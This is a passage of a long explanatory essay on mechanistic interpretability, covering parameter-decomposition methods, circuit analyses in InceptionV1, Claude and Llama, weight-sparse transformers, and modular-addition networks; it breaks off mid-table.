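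Deleting B would change nothing for the input (1, 1). Splitting W by neuron also gives two rank-one pieces, but both matter for each input in the table. If the network only received these two inputs, A and B would describe it more simply than the neurons would. Splitting by neuron would be simpler if the network only received (1, −3) and (3, −1), because each of those inputs gives one neuron a sum of zero. So the best way to divide a matrix depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

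### Three penalties

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the method Braun and colleagues introduced, writes all of a network's weights, θ, as a sum of components P₁ to P_C. Training adjusts the components to reduce three penalties:

- **Faithfulness:** the mean squared difference between θ and P₁ + … + P_C.
- **Minimality:** the difference between the original network's output and the output from only the k components that seem to matter most for the input.
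- **Simplicity:** the sum of |λ|ᵖ over the singular values λ of every matrix in the active components, with p between 0 and 1.

Singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions, and a rank-one matrix has only one nonzero singular value. W has singular values 4 and 2, while the only nonzero singular value is 4 for A and 2 for B. With p = 0.5, the simplicity penalty for the input (1, 1) is 2 if only component A is active, about 3.4 if W is undivided, and about 3.6 if W is split by neuron.

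APD picks the k components by estimating from gradients how much each one affects the output. These estimates can be poor, and researchers have to choose k without knowing how many mechanisms a real network uses at once. Even in toy models, APD worked only within a narrow range of settings. Every component also took up as much memory as the whole network. Braun and colleagues replied that more efficient versions were likely, and that training sparse autoencoders on every layer might take just as much computation.

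### Removing pieces at random

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) followed within months and needs less computation. It splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents. A matrix of 768 by 3,072 has about 2.4 million weights, but a rank-one piece of it needs only 3,840 numbers, split into one list for what it reads and one for what it writes. However, researchers must then work out which pieces belong to the same larger mechanism.

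Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) also does away with gradients and k. Small auxiliary networks learn to predict each piece's causal importance, g, for a given input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). During training, SPD multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays as it is, while a piece with g = 0 can end up anywhere between fully off and fully on. SPD keeps the faithfulness penalty and adds two for changes in the output, one with every layer masked in this way and one with a single layer masked at a time. A fourth penalty, the sum of gᵖ over all pieces, pushes importance down. There is no separate simplicity penalty because the pieces are rank-one from the start.

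The randomness helps catch pieces that only look removable. Suppose a decomposition of W contained A, B and two spurious pieces: C, which adds 2x₂ to both neurons' sums, and −C, which subtracts it again. All four still add up to W. For the input (1, 1), removing C and −C together leaves the sums at (4, 4), so switching off all the supposedly unneeded pieces at once would reveal no problem. But removing −C alone changes the sums to (6, 6).

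### Toy models with known answers

Researchers tested both methods on networks small enough that they had a good idea of the right answer. One was the toy model of superposition, which here stored five features in two hidden numbers. Its mechanisms should be the five columns of its weight matrix, one per feature. Standard matrix factorisation can't find them, because it gives at most two pieces for a matrix with two rows. APD and SPD both found all five. APD's pieces pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11 per cent too small, while SPD's were within 1 per cent of the right size.

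In a harder test, a network with 50 neurons learned to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), one for each input. Each function had to use several neurons, and each neuron had to contribute to several functions. Both methods split the weights going into the neurons into 100 pieces, one per function. A list of neurons would not have revealed these pieces. SPD also handled a version with the neurons spread over three layers, where APD struggled.

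The two methods gave different results for the weights coming out of the neurons. APD found roughly one component per function there too, but SPD found a single block of 50 pieces that were nearly always active together. Bushnaq and colleagues think a badly chosen k led APD to the wrong answer. They may well be right, but they admit that they didn't originally know which answer to expect. SPD also depends on its settings. When the pressure on importance was too low, a single input activated many pieces in the incoming weights, and when it was too high, SPD broke up the outgoing block and reproduced the network's output badly.

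### A small language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they had trained themselves. Random masks alone may miss the most damaging combination, so their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for masks that disrupt the output as much as possible and trains the pieces to withstand them.

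VPD adds a penalty on pieces that are needed for many inputs. The researchers had seen signs that some pieces did two unrelated jobs, one when the number they read was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. A rank-one piece can therefore be polysemantic, like a neuron.

The researchers decomposed all 24 weight matrices apart from those that convert tokens to and from the model's internal numbers. They allowed for 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 were still in use after training, and each token needed 205 on average. Many of the pieces had recognisable roles. For example, one in the second layer responds to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but".

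The penalties don't require a piece to make sense to a person, so the researchers also tested whether the pieces were understandable. They showed a language model several texts for which a piece mattered and one for which it didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Once they ignored very low importance values, the pieces did about as well as the latents of transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. On this evidence, pieces of the weights are about as easy to understand as learned features.

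Pieces of the weights are more clearly useful in attention layers, which have no neurons. One attention head in the second layer attends mostly to the previous token, and a researcher who studied heads one by one would probably attribute that behavior to this head. VPD found a pair of pieces that produce the behavior across several heads. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other pieces of the same matrix had little effect.

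The researchers also edited the model by hand, changing what one piece writes so that the model would put an "o" in emoticons. The edit worked but had some side effects, and ordinary fine-tuning still had an advantage. The researchers acknowledge that they cherry-picked this example.

### How much the pieces leave out

With all its pieces switched on, the decomposed model predicts text almost as well as the original, with an average cross-entropy error of 2.72 compared with 2.71. With only the pieces VPD marks as needed for each token, the error rises to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12 per cent of its training. Those pieces therefore leave out a good deal of what the model learned. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents scored 10 per cent on the same share-of-training measure when it replaced just one layer of GPT-4, though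 the two models may not be comparable.

The search for damaging masks exposed a bigger weakness, which is that masking some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces greatly changes the model's predictions. After 20 steps of searching, the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the masked model's predictions differ from the original's, was 0.83. It rose to 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320.

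This matters for anyone who hopes to understand the model one input at a time and then combine the explanations, because the pieces that explain one input must not invalidate the explanation of another when both sets are switched on. The researchers reply that complete robustness would be too strict, since an adversary can add up tiny, meaningless effects from many idle pieces. They suggest requiring robustness only to the removals that people are likely to make. That is reasonable for editing a model, but it is a weaker basis for saying that the pieces are its real mechanisms.

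### Reaching larger models

One way to handle a larger model is to decompose it for very few inputs. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to GPT-2 small using two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. They found 96 active pieces. Suppressing one or two in the first MLP block made the correct sport much less likely for one athlete and barely affected the other. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete, so they had removed only the link from Woods to golf.

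With so few inputs, most of the weights aren't needed, and training can use them to build a circuit that the original model didn't have. Christensen and Smith added penalties to discourage this. They also note earlier evidence that editing weights can change what a model outputs about a fact even if those weights don't store it, so a successful edit doesn't prove that they found the right weights.

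Another way is to decompose one matrix at a time. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) did this for one attention matrix in Qwen-3-8B and one matrix each in Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 small. Qwen-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, is the largest language model in this line of work so far. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), ties each rank-one piece to a learned feature and switches the piece on only when that feature is active. It trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output rather than the model's final output.

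A language model picked the odd text out 62 per cent of the time for ASPD's pieces of Gemma, but 20 per cent of the time for VPD's, which is no better than guessing. VPD had done well on its creators' own small model, so this result suggests that the method doesn't transfer easily to larger ones.

ASPD achieves this by giving up much of what set parameter decomposition apart. Its training doesn't require the pieces to add up to the original weights, or to be removable in any combination. It also goes back to using learned features to decide which pieces to look for. Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach. If they are right that weights alone don't determine the pieces, the choice between features and mechanisms as the basic units is less stark than Braun and colleagues presented it.

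### Is there one right set of pieces?

Even the full set of penalties doesn't always determine a single way to split the weights. If a layer passes two numbers on unchanged, any two directions at right angles give two rank-one pieces that work equally well. Bushnaq and colleagues accept this and treat such pieces as one larger component. But someone then has to decide which pieces to group, and the grouping method used with VPD has a setting that the researchers didn't tune carefully. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask more generally whether the field's own criteria guarantee a unique mechanistic explanation for a given behaviour.

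The best reply comes from an experiment in which researchers varied the number of pieces available to VPD eightfold. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all the latents they were given, often by splitting broad ones into narrower ones. VPD's masks discourage such splitting because the narrow pieces would interfere with one another whenever several were active together. The steady count is good evidence that the model limits how finely VPD can divide it, although two runs could still produce different pieces in equal numbers.

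Even a unique set of pieces wouldn't explain the whole computation, because the network also applies a nonlinear function, ReLU, to each neuron's sum. For the input (−1, 2), A contributes 2 and 2 to the two neurons' sums, and B contributes −3 and 3. The totals are −1 and 5, which ReLU turns into activations of 0 and 5. Applying ReLU to each piece's contributions separately and adding the results would give 2 and 5. Because the contributions no longer add up after ReLU, someone who understood A and B perfectly would still have to work out how they interact in each neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues have made only a preliminary study of these interactions in their language model.

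## How does understanding units relate to understanding circuits?

Whatever the basic units are, researchers still have to work out how they combine. Olah planned to start with the units, because nobody can interpret a weight without knowing what it connects. But some of the best evidence about a unit comes from the weights. For the curve neurons, three of the seven kinds of evidence came from them.

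Evidence from the weights is especially useful in later layers. A researcher can easily draw a thousand test curves, but might need a three-dimensional model of a dog to test a neuron that detects dogs' heads from any angle. Olah and colleagues found that several of their other tests were laborious for such complex features, while the weights remained easy to use.

### Is this a vicious circle?

If researchers need labels for the units to interpret the weights, and need the weights to label the units, they could end up with labels that support one another but are all wrong. Suppose neurons p and q have activations of either 0 or 1, and a later neuron computes ReLU(p + q − 1), so it is active only when both p and q are. If p detects wheels and q detects car windows, the later neuron probably detects cars. If p detects floppy ears and q detects snouts, it probably detects dogs. The weights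 are equally consistent with both interpretations.

Working upward from the input avoids this circularity because we already know what pixels represent. The first layer's weights apply directly to pixels, so a researcher can see from them that some neurons detect edges. The researcher can then use the next layer's weights to find neurons that detect lines, and then small curves. This is Olah's proof by induction again, and an early mistake still carries over into every later interpretation that depends on it.

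Researchers can also find out what p responds to without examining any weights, by showing the network photographs. If the photographs suggest wheels, they can then check whether p's incoming weights would make it respond to a round shape with spokes. Agreement between the two methods is some evidence that the interpretation is right, as it was for 3b:379. Interpretations of connected units help to check one another, but each can also be tested separately with photographs.

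The output is another fixed point, since the final units of a classifier stand for known classes and those of a language model stand for known tokens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced many circuits in a chat model and found that most began with features for particular words and ended with features that promoted particular words. The more abstract features were usually in between, where units are harder to understand because researchers have the least evidence about what they represent.

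### The dog-head circuit

InceptionV1 has to distinguish about a hundred breeds of dog, and many of its neurons respond to parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit through four layers to neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

The network detects heads through two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step and excite the same neurons only at the end. The network could instead have built these neurons by looking for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

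In a toy version, l and r are the evidence for a head facing left and a head facing right:

L = ReLU(l − r)

R = ReLU(r − l)

D = L + R

If l is 1 and r is 0, then L is 1, R is 0 and D is 1. A head facing the other way also gives D = 1. If l and r are both 1, they cancel and D is 0, whereas a neuron that added l and r would give 2. The real circuit is less strict, partly because some parts of a head also influence the final neurons directly, but Olah and colleagues say it has some of this either-or character.

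The weights also depend on position. Some neurons in the pathways detect a head with a neck, and the head excites them only if it is on the correct side. In the final step, the region that excites the neuron extends in a different direction for each orientation, so that the snouts end up at the same point.

Ordinary photographs of dogs wouldn't have revealed this arrangement, because either design would respond to a dog facing left or right. An image with strong evidence for both directions at once should excite the simpler detector more, which we can predict from the circuit but not from the unit's usual responses. However, Olah and colleagues could read the circuit only because they already had labels for its neurons, since without "left" and "right" the inhibition between the pathways is just a set of negative weights.

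They also planned to test their account by editing the weights. In the toy version, deleting the two inhibitory weights would change D from 0 to 2 when l and r are both 1. *Zoom In* doesn't report such a test, so its case for the circuit depends on the labels and how well the weights fit them.

### Two accounts of the same answer

Two research groups have studied how a language model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A model could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised the answer. The groups used different units, so comparing their accounts gives some idea of how much the choice of unit matters.

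Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024. They considered neurons too polysemantic to serve as the nodes of a circuit, so they trained a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary model whose 30 million learned features stand in for the MLP neurons. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and later layers. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of the features that contributed most to the answer and manually grouped features with related meanings.

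In the graph, "Dallas" features excited "Texas" features, which excited features that promote the word "Austin". Features for "capital" excited others that promote the names of capitals in general, and these also made "Austin" more likely. The graph also had direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with something closer to memory.

The graph describes the transcoder, which only approximates Claude, so the researchers also changed activations in Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features that promote capitals, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals. The researchers then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland,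 and the model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the two-step route, because a purely memorised link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't produce Sacramento.

Some of the agreement between the graph and these experiments is automatic. The method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the effects on features before that layer have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to changes in the model's answers.

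Arora and colleagues at Transluce repeated the study on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using the model's own MLP neurons. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the output by treating the network's nonlinear steps as linear for each prompt. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed their threshold. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which Transluce had generated earlier, and sorted these neurons into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

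They then multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. This could change the model's top answer for every group except "state", mostly in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model answer with the capitals of other states.

Arora and colleagues already knew the groups Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude when they chose 23 neurons out of 257, so the match between their groups and Claude's is less striking than they say. The interventions are better evidence, because they made the model name another capital, which the choice of labels couldn't have caused.

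Neurons don't always fit the name of their group well. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes one for words ending in "un". Both neurons may still be useful, since Houston is also in Texas and "Austin" ends with a similar sound. But someone who saw only their descriptions wouldn't guess that they help to name the capital of Texas.

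Both accounts leave a lot out. Lindsey and colleagues' graphs contain error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce and have no interpretation. Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Arora and colleagues' graph has no error nodes, because neurons are parts of the model itself, but their six groups omit 234 of the 257 neurons. Both methods also take the attention patterns as given. They can trace information about Dallas from one token to a later one, but they don't explain why the attention heads attended to the earlier token.

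### A hundred neurons for grammar

Arora and colleagues also measured how many neurons a model needs for a simpler task, making a verb agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", the next word should be "have", because the subject is plural. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and scored the model by how much it favoured the correct verb form over the wrong one.

To test a circuit, they fixed every MLP neuron outside it at its average activation and calculated

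faithfulness = (circuit's score − baseline) / (whole model's score − baseline)

The baseline is the score when all neurons are fixed at their averages. If the whole model scores 4, the circuit alone scores 3.6 and the baseline is 0, faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also did the opposite and fixed only the circuit's neurons, which should bring the score close to the baseline.

A circuit of about 100 of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons was enough to control its choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Earlier work had suggested that circuits needed far more neurons, partly because it used the MLP blocks' outputs, which aren't a privileged basis. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

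A short list of neurons can have many connections. When Arora and colleagues took the top 1,000 neurons and removed the weaker connections between them, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80 per cent of the effect. That is too many for anyone to read one by one, and the researchers acknowledge that reasonably complete circuits also contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

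### Does a neuron with a clear meaning matter?

These results concern groups of neurons. A single neuron may have a clear meaning but make little difference to the output. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues switched off individual units in image classifiers and found that a unit's selectivity for one class poorly predicted how much the network's performance depended on it. This finding is a problem for attempts to understand a network through its most readable neurons.

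Part of the explanation may be that overall accuracy can obscure effects on individual classes. If a classifier has 1,000 equally common classes and removing a neuron lowers accuracy on only one of them, by 10 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by just 0.01 points. Removing Bau's snow unit, described earlier, lowered accuracy on ski resorts by about 10 points, which is easy to see when accuracy is measured for that class alone.

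Backup neurons can also hide each other's effects when neurons are removed one at a time. For example, two neurons might each have an activation of 1 for dogs, and the network might recognise a dog whenever their sum is above 0.5. Removing either one changes nothing, so someone who tested them separately would conclude that neither mattered, even though removing both makes the network miss every dog.

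Changing one neuron is sometimes enough to change a model's answer. Arora and colleagues took the neuron in the "say a capital" group that contributed most to the output and multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2. For most of their 50 questions about state capitals, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state. Huang and colleagues had found no task in GPT-2 XL for which changing one neuron was enough, so the result may depend on the model or the task. A neuron's importance also depends on which inputs a researcher tests and which other neurons can perform the same function.

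### Models with very few connections

Another way to get readable circuits is to train a model with far fewer connections, so that each neuron is less likely to mix unrelated things. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

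They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For each one, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when every other node was fixed at its average activation. A node was a neuron or a single channel through which a component reads or writes, and an edge was one nonzero weight. The sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only a task's circuit badly damaged performance on that task.

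One circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps:

1. One early neuron is active for both kinds of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the current position. A positive value leads to a double closing mark and a negative value to a single one.

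A second circuit counts brackets to decide whether a list should end with "]" or "]]". An attention head averages an open-bracket detector over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues realised that such an average should be easy to fool. The following toy numbers, with a threshold of 0.15, show why:

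| Text | Open brackets | Tokens | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | ]] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | ] (wrong) |
| Simple list after a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | ]] (wrong) |

The real model made both kinds of mistake. Predicting unfamiliar errors is a much harder test than explaining answers the researchers had already seen. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

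Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, having fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a frontier model. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says that having to train a special model is a downside, which the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

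A sparse model might still help explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. When they changed the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to use a single quotation mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

### Circuits that work for the wrong reason

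A small circuit may do a task differently from the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple English stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then searched for a circuit that does a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The circuit for choosing "he" or "she", which the model really does, took about 10 nodes. If the search only uncovered what the model already does, it should not have found such a small circuit for the nonsense task.

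A unit's meaning can change when the search removes the nodes around it. One node had negative activations for women's names in the reduced circuit, but positive activations for men's names in the full model. Another detected questions in the circuit but not in the full model. Someone who labelled these nodes from the circuit alone would describe the full model wrongly, even if the labels were clear and well tested.

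Drori also searched for circuits using sentences that always contained one man's name and one woman's name. The correct pronoun matched the first name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second. Many of the circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model got 81 per cent of those sentences right.

Drori doesn't take this as evidence against sparse training, because the problem is the search, which can combine nodes in ways the model never uses. The problem may also be worse in his experiments than in Gao and colleagues', because he set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages. One commenter on the post suspected that recent work on neurons has the same problem, but hadn't checked. The risk is probably smaller for Arora and colleagues' grammar circuit, because they ranked neurons by their estimated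 contributions to the full model instead of searching for a combination that worked after removing the rest.

### Reading one weight at a time

Sparse models also let researchers test whether a weight can be understood without first understanding the units it connects. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set weights to zero one at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short Python function to predict those places. For one weight, the function returned true whenever the current word was "import" or "from".

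To score a function, the researchers restored the weight only where the function was true and measured how much of the lost performance came back. They also restored it only where the function was false, which should recover very little. Suppose removing a weight raises the model's error from 2.00 to 2.10. Restoring it only where the function is true lowers the error to 2.01, which recovers 90 per cent of the lost performance. Restoring it only where the function is false lowers the error to 2.09, which recovers 10 per cent. The function's score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.9. A weight passed if its best function scored at least 0.75 and was true in no more than half of all positions.

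On new text, 15 and 9.6 per cent of the nonzero weights in two sparse models passed reliably, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two dense models. The functions could use only nearby tokens, so some of the weights that failed may have had a simple role that the functions couldn't express.

The method can also show that a unit's label, though correct, covers several separate functions. For example, one neuron in Gao and colleagues' model appeared to detect numbers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined its nine nonzero incoming weights and found that different weights mattered for numbers with one, two or three digits.

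This method weakens the claim that nobody can understand a weight without understanding the units it connects, because a researcher can learn when the weight matters without knowing anything about those units. But as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge, knowing when a weight matters doesn't show what it computes. The researcher would also need to know what goes into the weight and what later units do with the result.

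### Can either be understood alone?

The circuit for quotation marks is about as well understood as any circuit in a language model, but its individual units are less well understood. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only 9. Some of its nodes also have more than one meaning when the model processes ordinary code. This doesn't affect the explanation of how the model closes quotations, but it would matter to someone who wanted to edit one of the neurons without side effects.

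Another example is one of the "Texas" features in the Dallas graph, which responds to law and government in Texas. A description of the feature has to include the legal part, but an explanation of this circuit can leave it out because it seems irrelevant to naming the capital.

An explanation of a circuit can be useful even when it leaves out some of the circuit's units. The simple account of bracket counting omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with over 1,200 connections, and still predicted two kinds of mistake. This shows that the account captured something the model really does, but not what the missing neurons contribute or whether the account would hold for other kinds of code.

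People can also learn a lot about a unit without knowing its circuit. Photographs and drawings alone were strong evidence that 3b:379 detects curves. But two of the five requirements for a full account of a unit are about circuits, since they concern its incoming weights and how the network later uses it. Fully understanding a unit therefore requires understanding its circuits, even though a circuit can be understood for one task without fully understanding its units. If a neuron takes part in many circuits, explaining it completely may take more work than explaining any one of them.

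## Has any whole network been understood this way?

Olah ended his 2020 talk with a challenge to fully understand a single neural network. He said no one yet understood any non-trivial one. He thought that showing it was possible, even with immense effort, would profoundly change the discussion of neural networks, though he also wondered how to formalise the goal.

InceptionV1 was the obvious target because his group had already worked on it so much. They understood about 3,000 of its roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80 per cent coverage in early vision (the first five layers, which have 1,056 neurons). If coverage means the share of neurons understood, about 840 of the 3,000 were in these layers, and the group understood only about a quarter of the neurons in the rest of the network. They had studied a few neurons for months and many others for only a few minutes.

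The talk gave some evidence that this partial understanding was sound. When the researchers removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. They also rebuilt hundreds of neurons across five layers by hand to make curve detectors, though these neurons are still a small part of the network.

Nobody appears to have finished cataloguing the original InceptionV1. Gorton describes polysemantic neurons as an obstacle for the original project, and even a complete list of neurons would have left out the additional curve detectors she found. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) addresses a question the project had left open, about how the parallel branches of the later layers specialize. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 doesn't complete the catalogue either, because it is a different network.

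### Addition on a clock

Researchers have got much further with small networks trained on simple mathematical tasks. The best-known task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113. It had four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and found that it used this algorithm:

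1. Turn the numbers a and b into angles, wa and wb, and store the sine and cosine of each. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is called the frequency.
2. Combine these to get the sine and cosine of w(a + b). For example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, calculate cos(w(a + b − c)). This is 1 for the right answer.
4. Do this for several frequencies, add up the results, and choose the c with the highest total.

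The wrapping needs no separate step, because adding 113 to a number turns its angle through a whole number of circles.

One frequency isn't enough to separate the right answer clearly from every wrong one. The network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the scores are:

| Answer | Frequency 52 alone | All five |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong by 1 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
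| Wrong by 13 | 0.99 | 1.5 |

Frequency 52 alone barely distinguishes the right answer from one that is wrong by 13, but the five together do so easily.

Nanda and colleagues checked the account against the weights, the activations and the effects of ablation. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the network's error by only 3 per cent and didn't change its accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output seriously worsened the network's performance, while removing everything else reduced the error by 70 per cent.

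The account also explained a delayed improvement during training, known as grokking. The network memorised its training examples quickly, but did badly on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. The researchers tracked the five frequencies and found that the general method had formed well before this jump, which came as training removed the memorised answers.

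### Do other networks add in the same way?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended this work to other mathematical operations that combine two elements to give a third. But different networks can learn to do the same addition in different ways. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), networks with only MLP layers used every available frequency, transformers used far fewer, and changes to the training settings could produce different circuits. The paper proposes one abstract algorithm behind these differences. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an account of two-layer networks from the start of training to the final model.

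So there may be a general answer to how networks add, but finding out what each neuron does still requires looking at the particular network.

### Neurons as rectangles

The algorithm needs to multiply sines and cosines together, but ReLU doesn't multiply anything. Nanda and colleagues had shown that the right products could be read from the neurons' activations, but not how the neurons produced them.

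Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) answered this in *Modular addition without black-boxes* for a variant of the network that adds numbers modulo 59. Its attention heads give both numbers equal weight, so the MLP receives the average of two points on a circle. For example, the average of points at 20 and 60 degrees lies at 40 degrees. The algorithm needs the sum, 80 degrees, so the MLP has to double the angle.

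Let u be the halved angle, w(a + b)/2. Each neuron has a phase, φ, which is a fixed angle set by its incoming weights. Leaving out scale factors, the neuron's activation is ReLU(cos(u + φ)), and its effect on the score of answer c is this activation multiplied by cos(wc + 2φ). The researchers found the doubled phase, 2φ, in the trained weights, where it held almost exactly. It matters because of the following identity, where the integral runs over a full circle of phases:

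∫ ReLU(cos(u + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is two-thirds of the score from step 3 of the algorithm. An integral is the area under a curve, which one can estimate by adding up the areas of thin rectangles. In this network, each neuron supplies one rectangle.

Five neurons with evenly spaced phases are enough to show how this works. The table gives each neuron's activation multiplied by its weight to the right answer, for two inputs.

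| Phase | u = 0° | u = 36° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.81 × 0.31 = 0.25 |
| 72° | 0.31 × −0.81 = −0.25 | 0 |
| 144° | 0 | 0 |
| 216° | 0 | 0 |
| 288° | 0.31 × −0.81 = −0.25 | 0.81 × 0.31 = 0.25 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each rectangle is a fifth of a circle wide, or about 1.26 radians, so the area is 0.63 in both cases. The exact answer is 0.67.

The neuron at 288 degrees lowers the right answer's score for the first input and raises it for the second. Someone who studied it alone could find an exact formula for its activation and still think its effect was wrong half the time. Its negative contribution makes sense only as one term in a sum that gives the right answer. The neuron has one simple formula, so it isn't polysemantic, but its role isn't visible without the rest of the group.

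In the real network, the rectangles came within 3 to 5 per cent of the true area on average, but the account was incomplete. When a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the centre, so the MLP receives hardly any signal at that frequency. The network's outputs should then be weak, but they weren't. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a small second component in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, which adds most to the right answer's score where the main component fails. The main frequency explained over 96 per cent of the variation in most neurons' weighted sums, so it would have been easy to dismiss the rest as noise.

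The account doesn't fit every network either. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, each neuron wrote the same main frequency it read, apart from neurons that were mostly constant. Another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions. The doubled phase held closely at every main frequency in only 78 of the 100.

### Testing an explanation with a proof

Yip and colleagues also used their account to prove an upper limit on the error without running the network on every input. The limit was 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency, while the real error was 3 to 5 per cent. The limit is still informative, since an estimate of zero would be wrong by 100 per cent. They attribute the gap to what they don't understand about the rectangles, such as how errors in neighbouring ones partly cancel out.

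Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed this test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A researcher uses an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. A good explanation should make the proof short and the bound close to the network's real accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the test works for causal-mechanistic explanations found by any other method.

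Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks had one attention head and no MLP neurons, and averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so a number gets nearly 500 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 5.

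The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on each network. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Strategy | Calculations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
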